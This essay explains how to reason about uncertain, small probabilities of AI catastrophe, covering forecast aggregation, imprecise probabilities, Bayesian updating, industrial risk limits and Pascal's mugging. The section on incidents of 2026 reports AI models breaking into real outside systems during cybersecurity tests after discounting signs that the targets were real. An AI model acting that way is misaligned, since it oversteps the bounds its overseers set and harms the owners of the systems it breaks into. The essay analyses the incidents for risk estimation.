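Some sceptics look at the record of everyone who has ever predicted catastrophe. The political scientist John Mueller collected examples about nuclear weapons in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless the great powers restricted them. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. If so many intelligent people have been wrong about catastrophe, perhaps we should expect those who worry about AI to be wrong too.

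This is good evidence against confident predictions with short deadlines, such as Snow's and Ehrlich's, but much weaker evidence against giving AI catastrophe a 5% chance, since events with a 5% chance usually don't happen. If a hundred people had each given a different disaster a 5% chance and none had occurred, we would have reason to doubt their forecasts, because the probability of that is only 0.6% if the forecasts were sound and independent. But few people who predicted disasters gave probabilities, and many of them were warning about the same thing. Some predicted disasters also didn't happen because people listened to the warnings. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so its recovery shouldn't count against the scientists who raised the alarm.

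Another reply is that nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so survivors will find only failed ones, whether the risk was tiny or enormous. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this kind of bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. Although he could not have observed any other result, he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

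If an AI disaster had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would know about it. The fact that none has happened is therefore ordinary evidence that the risk is low, even if our survival is not ordinary evidence about the risk of extinction. But there is very little of this evidence so far. Four years without such a disaster since the release of ChatGPT are only about 1.04 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%.

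## Being unsure of the probability itself

Two people can give an event the same 10% chance on very different grounds. An insurer who has seen 100 of 1,000 similar machines fail gives the next one a 10% chance of failing. Someone who knows almost nothing about a new kind of machine might also guess 10%. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight.

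The insurer and the guesser should accept the same bet on the next machine. If a failure costs $1,000, both expect to lose $100. But the guesser should react more to news. One simple way to model a guess is to treat it as if it came from only ten machines, one of which failed. If the next machine fails, the guesser's estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%, while the insurer's rises to 101 in 1,001, still about 10%. If the next ten machines all work instead, the guesser's estimate drops to 5% and the insurer's to 9.9%.

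Their bets also differ over a longer run. The insurer should put the chance of at least one failure among the next ten machines at 65%, but the guesser should put it at only 53%, because the new machines may turn out to be very reliable. Similarly, if someone's yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is mostly a guess, compounding it as if it were constant will overstate the risk over a century, since each year without a catastrophe should lower the estimate a little.

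Most credences about AI catastrophe rest on little evidence. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' limited access to the models, and the way developers build models, by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of designing parts they understand. People with such credences should expect to change them, and have more reason than the insurer to pay for research before making a decision that can wait.

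### When the calculation may be wrong

Sometimes an expert calculates that a risk is tiny, and the result looks far more solid than a guess. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that we shouldn't take such a figure at face value, because it is the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

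P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

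A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

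The paper's main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A study behind the safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, New York, put the chance of one such disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real gap in the study. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without correcting for the anthropic shadow. When they corrected this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion.

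Some physicists have claimed even more certainty. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the argument about flawed calculations to courts judging risky experiments. It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

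The hardest number to estimate is P(X given not A). Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is for the collider, but they think it would be bold to put it below 0.15% without a further argument. This seems too strict. A failed proof of safety isn't evidence of danger, so when one fails, we go back to whatever we would have believed without it. They give a similar answer to the worry that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it.

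For AI, the probability to fall back on is larger, because people have described plausible ways for it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050 is 1 in 100,000, and is 95% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, the sceptic would defer to the median expert in the LEAP survey, who said 2%. The total probability is then about 0.1%, a hundred times the sceptic's original figure. To justify a much lower figure, the sceptic would need a second argument that didn't share the first one's weaknesses.

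The same formula lowers confident predictions of doom. Someone whose argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but who is only 80% sure the argument is sound and would otherwise say 10%, should estimate about 81%. The formula lowers estimates such as 5% much less, since they usually already allow for the forecaster's doubts.

### Ten opinions and three averages

We can ask several people instead of relying on one argument, but then we have to combine their answers. Suppose nine people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. There are three common ways to summarise these estimates.

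The median is the middle answer, 0.1%. The arithmetic mean adds the ten probabilities and divides by ten, which gives 2.1%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability to odds by dividing the probability that something happens by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the ten odds together, taking the tenth root and converting back to a probability gives 0.17%.

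| Summary | Tenth person says 20% | Tenth person says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.1% | 5.1% |

If the catastrophe would kill 830 million people, a tenth of humanity, the expected loss is 830,000 deaths using the median answer and about 17 million using the arithmetic mean. Anyone using these answers to decide how much to spend on prevention has to choose one of these figures or justify one in between.

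*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the arithmetic mean. If one of the ten people has the right model of the world and you have no idea which, the mean is your probability. The arithmetic mean also keeps the probabilities of mutually exclusive events consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, for a total of 100%. The geometric method gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

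A commenter on the essay offered a counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The reply was that we know the tenth person is wrong. Suppose instead that the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people might calculate that a random virus would almost never contain it, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID. The ten estimates could be the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

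The case for the geometric mean rests partly on its record. Other commenters pointed out that it and the median have consistently been more accurate than the arithmetic mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. One explanation is that people with extreme forecasts often know something the others don't, and the arithmetic mean barely distinguishes 0.1% from one in a billion. Another advantage is that if everyone agrees a discovery should triple the odds, the geometric method gives the same result whether they combine their forecasts before or after tripling them. But a good record on ordinary questions is limited support for using it on catastrophes. If the event doesn't happen, the usual scoring rules give almost the same score to forecasts of 0.1% and 2%, but the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding on precautions.

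The median protects against jokes, typing errors and people who misread the question, and it describes the typical member of a group well. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. If four of the ten people had said 99%, the median would still be 0.1%.

This is why multiplying a survey's median by a number of deaths doesn't give the panel's expected loss. The LEAP experts' median was 2%, but their mean could be well above that, just as the mean was well above the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Careless answers may have raised the researchers' mean, so surveys should publish the full distribution of answers to show how much of the mean comes from a few people.

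### Dissolving the risk

The choice of average also explains much of a surprising result in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates, a health economist, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, they estimated the probability of each of six steps, closely following Carlsmith's, that lead to an AI escaping control and permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%.

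One low probability in a chain like this keeps the total low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step, even at 100%, can't raise that. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method on the question of why we see no aliens. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain a great many civilisations or only ours, the average number is enormous, but it wouldn't be surprising to see no others.

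The main objection is that the average risk hasn't fallen. When the computer picks each answer independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random error. So the 5,000 forecasts still average about 18.7%, which is the number that matters for a bet or an expected loss. Bates acknowledges that the simple mean is much higher than 1.6%, and that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

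Picking the answers independently is also questionable. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align probably also thinks it will be hard to contain, and mixing different people's answers removes this correlation. Restoring it would usually raise the average. The respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk did average 23.2%, somewhat above the product, though there could be other reasons for that. The result also assumes there is only one route to disaster. If any of several routes would be enough, one high probability keeps the total risk high, just as one low probability keeps it low in a chain. Bates says the conclusion holds only under specific assumptions about structure.

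The analysis is still useful for showing where the risk lies. The half of the forecasts below 3% can contribute at most about 1.5 percentage points to the average of 18.7%, so more than nine tenths of the risk must come from the other half, including the roughly 5% of forecasts that put catastrophe at 50% or higher. Bates concludes that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Even a 1.6% risk of death would make a patient think hard about an operation, and Bates also concludes that most precautions that were worth taking before the analysis still are.

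### Giving a range

Some philosophers and statisticians think it is wrong to reduce this kind of uncertainty to one number. In their view, a person can say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is somewhere between 0.1% and 10% without picking a number in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person to a committee whose members each have a precise probability. If you have tossed a coin a hundred times and about half the tosses came up heads, all the members put the probability of heads at 50%. If you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, their answers range from 0% to 100%.

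People's answers to a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg suggest that many do think this way. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Both choices make sense, however, for someone who prefers known odds to unknown ones. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the urn.

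Combining precise probabilities can also produce a range. Suppose each of the Delphi study's 18 riskiest areas had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If we knew nothing about how they were related, the chance of a catastrophe in at least one could be anywhere from 10%, if they all happened together or not at all, to 100%, if at least one was bound to happen.

To act on a range of probabilities, we need a decision rule. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The precaution pays for itself if the catastrophe has more than a 1% chance of happening. With a range of 0.1% to 10%, the expected saving is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to take the precaution.

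*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes a cautious rule that judges each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability in the range. Here that means assuming 10% and buying the precaution. But precautions can also be dangerous. If this one had a 0% to 20% chance of causing a different trillion-dollar disaster, its worst expected cost would be $210 billion, against $100 billion for doing nothing, and the same rule would reject it. The rule's recommendation therefore depends heavily on which dangers people have thought to include. The rule also guards only against uncertainty about the probability. As *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out, once the probabilities are fixed, it will accept a severe risk that is favourable on average.

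The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one probability in the range. This rule would allow us either to buy the precaution or to refuse it. A third possibility is a weighted average of the two ends of the range. Giving the top a weight of one tenth yields 1.09%, just enough to justify buying, while a weight of one twentieth yields about 0.6%, which is too low. But someone has to defend the weight, which may be no easier than defending a probability.

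Critics complain that a wide range of probabilities gives no guidance. Under Levi's rule, it gives none on the $10 billion precaution, but it does at some other prices. Every member of the committee would pay $500 million for the same protection, and none would pay $200 billion. For prices in between, defenders of ranges answer that the evidence doesn't settle whether to pay, and that a precise number would only hide this.

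Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a more technical objection. Suppose you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. A person whose probability for heads ranges from 0% to 100% might still refuse each one, since either could be a bad bet on its own. Other philosophers replied that some rules for making decisions with ranges do forbid refusing both, and Elga accepted this in a correction. Someone who judges precautions one at a time could similarly reject two that look doubtful separately but are certain to help together.

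Ordinary evidence also can't narrow a range of 0% to 100%, because the range always includes starting probabilities so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence hardly changes them. So a person who wants to learn from evidence has to rule out some probabilities at the start.

### Two ways to misuse ignorance

Some people reason that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. The blogger Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, and that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", like every other future one might imagine.

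Alexander asks what we would say if astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Nor could we list a hundred things the aliens might want and conclude that the chance of their killing us was 1%, because the items needn't be equally likely. Cowen's better point, which Alexander quotes but doesn't answer directly, is that destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments by which a society copes, so people who think about AI for a long time may become more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. That is a reason to lower an estimate somewhat, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

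The opposite mistake is to think that catastrophe must be likely because we can't rule it out. Alexander could encourage this mistake when he says that we should give 50% to a statement about which we are totally uncertain, such as "bloxors are greeblic". Applied to AI, this rule would give 50% to extinction, 50% to a large-scale catastrophe with survivors and 50% to neither, which adds up to 150%. Alexander doesn't use it that way. His own figure for extinction was 33%, and he says that any estimate other than 50% needs a specific argument. But an estimate of 50% also needs a specific argument when the statement describes one particular outcome among many.

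We can't avoid both mistakes by refusing to estimate anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against its 1986 launch even though they had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using whatever rough probabilities they have.

### Learning from the incidents of 2026

Rough probabilities can still improve as evidence comes in. Suppose your credence in an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 is 2%, and you then learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To update, multiply the odds by three:

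new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The evidence triples the odds of catastrophe from 2:98 to 6:98, so the new probability is 6/104, or about 5.8%. The same result comes from counting 1,000 possible futures, 20 of which end in catastrophe. If the evidence turns up in 60% of those 20 and in 20% of the other 980, it turns up in 12 catastrophic futures and 196 safe ones. Catastrophe therefore occurs in 12 of the 208 futures where the evidence turns up, or about 5.8%.

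Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models. LEAP's survey on catastrophe closed in June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the first of its own incidents, so the survey's 2% estimate could not account for them.

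People can agree about what happened and still disagree about the likelihood ratio. Someone who focuses on the testers' mistake may think that companies running thousands of hacking tests were bound to connect a model to the internet eventually, whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run. They might put the chance of such incidents at 90% if a catastrophe is coming and 60% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5, which raises 2% to 3%. Someone who focuses on the models' recklessness may think that well-aligned systems would have stopped when they saw signs that the targets were real. They might say 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6, which raises 2% to 11%. The ratio could even be below 1 for someone who expected worse, such as attempts to hide the break-ins, or who thinks early embarrassments make companies more careful.

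They may also disagree about how many pieces of evidence there are. Anthropic's four incidents weren't independent, because they involved related models in similar tests at one company. Once we know about the first, the other three are much less surprising. Tripling the odds for each incident would therefore overstate the evidence, multiplying the odds by 81 and raising 2% to 62%. The cases at Meta and Google add more, since they involved different developers, but those companies train and test their models in similar ways. A fair count would also include the tests in which models noticed that a system was real and left it alone, which are much less likely to make the news.

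The ratio also depends on the severity threshold. A break-in by a reckless model is stronger evidence that a costly cyberattack will happen than that a tenth of humanity will die, because the larger disaster would require much more to go wrong. A ratio of 3 would raise the LEAP experts' probability of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from 62% to 83%. Someone could reasonably accept that update and barely change their probability of a global catastrophe.

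## When a small probability is large enough to act on

An estimate can be very uncertain and still be high enough to justify a precaution. The LEAP experts gave a 2% chance that AI will kill over a tenth of humanity by 2050. On that estimate, the expected loss is at least 2% of 830 million deaths, or 16.6 million, which averages nearly 700,000 a year. That is more than half the number killed in road accidents, about 1.2 million a year, which hardly anyone thinks governments should ignore.

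It doesn't follow that AI safety deserves more than half as much money as road safety. We know roughly how many lives seat belts and speed limits save, but much less about which precautions against AI would work.

### What a precaution changes

A precaution is worth taking if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is everything people give up for it, including money, delayed benefits and any new risks. The level of the risk does not appear in the formula. It only sets a ceiling, because nobody can lower a 2% risk by more than two percentage points. A 10% risk that nobody can reduce justifies no precautions, though it may justify research to find some. A 0.5% risk of losing 830 million people would easily justify a $1 billion programme that halved it, at less than $500 for each expected life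 saved.

Gowers is right to base his calculation on the reduction in probability. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points gives his figure of eight million expected lives saved, even if he is very unsure of the probability itself. Other measures might reduce the risk by more. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who founded the institute Gowers advises, readily admits that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

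In the Delphi study, experts did not always expect cost-effective measures to reduce a larger risk by more. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a higher probability of catastrophe (21.0%) than competitive dynamics, meaning reckless races between companies or states (16.6%). But they expected such measures to lower the risk from races by about ten percentage points and the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by about nine. Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons for larger reductions in some risks: those risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have started higher. The study doesn't show which of these reasons apply. It also doesn't show which measures are worth their cost, because the experts were told to imagine cost-effective ones.

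Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows what works, but it wastes money if the largest risk is also the hardest to reduce. Each additional million dollars should go wherever it prevents the most harm.

People can easily overestimate how much a precaution reduces risk. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimates the risk from superhuman AI by multiplying the probabilities that such a system becomes affordable, that someone gives it dangerous instructions and that our defences fail. He adds that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. That is true only if dangerous instructions were unlikely to begin with. If a million people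 had access, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the system, somebody would almost certainly do so. With only a thousand people, the chance would still be 9.5%, so the thousandfold cut in access would reduce the risk only about tenfold.

It is just as easy to overlook the good that a precaution would prevent or delay. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of electricity. It puts each person's risk of being killed by electricity at about one in a million a year, but notes that electricity also provides light, heat and power for life-support machines, and so saves many more lives than it takes. A ban would therefore make people less safe.

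The same could be true of slowing down AI. Suppose a policy moved the world from rapid to slow progress and so lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by 2050 from 5% to 1%, the LEAP experts' figures for the two scenarios. The policy would save about 33 million expected lives, or 1.4 million a year. But about 60 million people die every year. If rapid progress would bring medical advances that prevented more than about 2.3% of those deaths, and slow progress would not, the policy would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

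This calculation is rough, and it probably favours speed, because it assumes that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity when it could kill far more. Bengio answers people who stress AI's benefits by saying that we need to reduce the dangers to enjoy those benefits. He is right about a catastrophe large enough to destroy the benefits, but delay still harms people who die waiting for a treatment.

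### How much risk other industries accept

Besides weighing costs and benefits, many regulators set a level of risk above which they expect action. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many such frameworks. The standards for nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants allow far less risk than that, but each applies to something much smaller than a whole technology.

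The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two main probability benchmarks for reactor accidents. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) records that in 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark for severe core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Core damage may not hurt anyone outside the plant, so the guideline for a large release of radioactive material is stricter, at less than 1 in 1,000,000. The calculations were too uncertain for the Commission to make either figure a licensing requirement. In 1993 the NRC also gave up trying to define "large release" because it was too difficult. When the NRC considers ordering improvements beyond what adequate protection requires, it asks whether they would make the plant substantially safer and whether the gain justifies the cost.

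*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives airliners a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. "Catastrophic" means that two or more people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Engineers aimed for less than one, then divided that among an assumed 100 kinds of failure that could bring down a large aircraft, which gave the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a design is safe.

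HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out activities with "unacceptable" risks, whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep them. It allows "tolerable" risks if operators keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It usually requires no further action on "broadly acceptable" risks unless a reasonably practicable improvement is available. HSE considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit came from a decision about chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

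| Standard | Event | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | One reactor |
| NRC guideline | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | One reactor |
| FAA guideline | Failure that kills two or more people | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | One failure condition on an aircraft |
| HSE criterion | Accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | One major industrial activity |

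Like HSE, the LEAP experts used a threshold of 50 deaths. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least that many deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If the risk were constant, that would be almost 4% a year, which is nearly 200 times HSE's limit and too high for HSE to let a chemical plant keep operating next to a housing estate.

But HSE's limit applies to a single plant. If 200 plants each had a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of such an accident, the chance of at least one among them would also be about 4% a year. Companies, armies and hospitals use AI in far more than 200 places, so each use could meet HSE's limit even if the technology as a whole had the risk LEAP's experts describe. The event they describe also need not involve any deaths if it causes enough damage. HSE says its criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush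 in a stadium.

HSE's limits for individuals are a better comparison because they concern the risk to one person. For members of the public exposed to a risk in the wider interest of society, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and anything below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 gives the average person about a 1 in 12,000 chance of dying that way each year, which is just inside the limit but about 80 times the broadly acceptable level. If the chance is 5%, the experts' figure for rapid progress, the risk is about twice the limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a risk at least 100 times the limit.

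Going by these figures, a British regulator would probably want even a 2% probability reduced. The engineers who assess a chemical plant have much better evidence than LEAP's forecasters. But most industries keep their risks far below the limit. In the late 1990s, for example, the use of gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

Within the tolerable region, HSE gives safety more weight than cost. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, says that operators must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before they became excessive. An operator close to the upper limit might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per expected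 death prevented, while one with a much lower risk could stop at a smaller sum. The reason for this difference is fairness, which expected loss alone does not capture: people who already bear a high risk for the benefit of others have a stronger claim to protection.

AI companies mostly don't use such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model must have extra safeguards. A company might, for example, tighten its security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Abilities are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster, but the public can't tell from a capability threshold how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

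*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a further difficulty with ordinary risk assessment. If we treat an existential catastrophe as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of one seems to make a model's risk infinite. The paper recommends ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to ease the problem. ALARP directs attention to what developers can do, but it works only if the loss is finite. If it were infinite, no cost could be disproportionate to even the slightest reduction in risk.

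### Probabilities too small to count

Very large finite losses cause similar trouble. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward later. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however low the probability he gives to receiving the reward, the mugger can promise one large enough to make the expected gain exceed the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value, and his probability doesn't fall as the promises grow, he has to hand over the wallet.

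One response is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019), and puts his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die in the next 24 hours, a risk such a man doesn't worry about.

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the US Supreme Court has also sometimes let government agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), for instance, it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing reactors, that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment. Phillips-Robins proposes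 that agencies stop dismissing risks merely because they fall below an arbitrary probability. Noam Kolt, a law professor, similarly complains that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

Rounding down is awkward even for ordinary risks, because the result depends on how we divide them up. A risk of 0.009% a year is below Buffon's threshold, so someone who considered one year at a time would always ignore it. Over a century it adds up to 0.9%, which is 90 times the threshold. Much the same happens if we divide one danger into a hundred detailed scenarios and dismiss each separately.

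Philosophers have also found deeper problems with weighing small probabilities against large stakes. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the probability by another 0.001% of itself, while again increasing the number of lives enormously, seems better still. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, and further steps can make it as low as you like. If every step is an improvement, a minuscule chance of saving an unimaginable number of people is better than certainly saving one.

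Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) accepts this conclusion. Wilkinson argues that rejecting it is worse, since we would have to refuse some trade that looks obviously good, and our choices could depend on remote events unaffected by them. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", are more neutral. They show that any theory must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that we should give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one. It can be timid, so that we may pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

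None of this obliges Pascal to pay, because the probability he assigns to the mugger's promises should fall as they grow. If a promise is ten times as large but a hundredth as likely to be kept, its expected value falls by nine tenths. Phillips-Robins applies this reasoning to public policy. A claim that a programme will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the evaluation. This is a good reason to distrust large estimates of Δp, although it doesn't show that probabilities always fall fast enough to avoid the paradox.

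A risk between 0.1% and 10% is far too large to raise these problems. Even 0.1% is about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, and ten times Buffon's threshold.

The chance that a particular action will prevent a catastrophe may be much smaller than the risk of the catastrophe itself. A government programme that lowers the risk from 2% to 1.9% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing it, which is not an unusually small probability. One donor might have only a one-in-a-billion chance. But with 830 million lives at stake, that donor would save 0.83 of a life in expectation, which is a good result for a moderate donation and hardly a case of Pascal's mugging. If everyone in this position rounded their own contribution down to zero, they would lose the much larger effect of acting together.

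Arguments about the distant future are more vulnerable to claims about tiny probabilities. Bostrom has estimated that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then save a million lives in expectation. Almost any project that can be linked to extinction could claim an effect that small, and nobody could check the claim. Someone who cares greatly about future generations can reject such claims and still support measures that would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

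Putting a lower dollar value on preventing extinction also avoids this. Phillips-Robins reports that Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, gave $600 trillion as a minimum estimate of extinction's cost, which is only about $72,000 for each person alive today. At that figure, eliminating a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $600,000, and eliminating a 0.1% chance is worth $600 billion.

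### Precaution and heavy tails

Some people want to avoid these calculations altogether. Under most versions of the precautionary principle, which is popular in environmental law, we should act strongly against extreme threats even when we don't know their probability. In the strictest version, called maximin, we choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The main objection is that every option often has its own dangers. Cass Sunstein has argued that we therefore can't use the principle to decide whether to adopt or ban a risky technology. AI might cause a catastrophe, or it might cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would very probably save thousands of lives, but has a 0.001% chance of causing serious harm that the trials missed. If millions of people took it, the worst case would be terrible, so a regulator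 using maximin would have to reject it. Maximin also doesn't help in preparing for a pandemic, because no available policy rules out the worst case.

Defenders can limit the principle to threats above some level of plausibility, but then they need probabilities after all. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version that avoids the objection. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this is a sound reply to anyone who wants proof of danger before acting. But it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective, so we still have to estimate how much they would reduce the risk.

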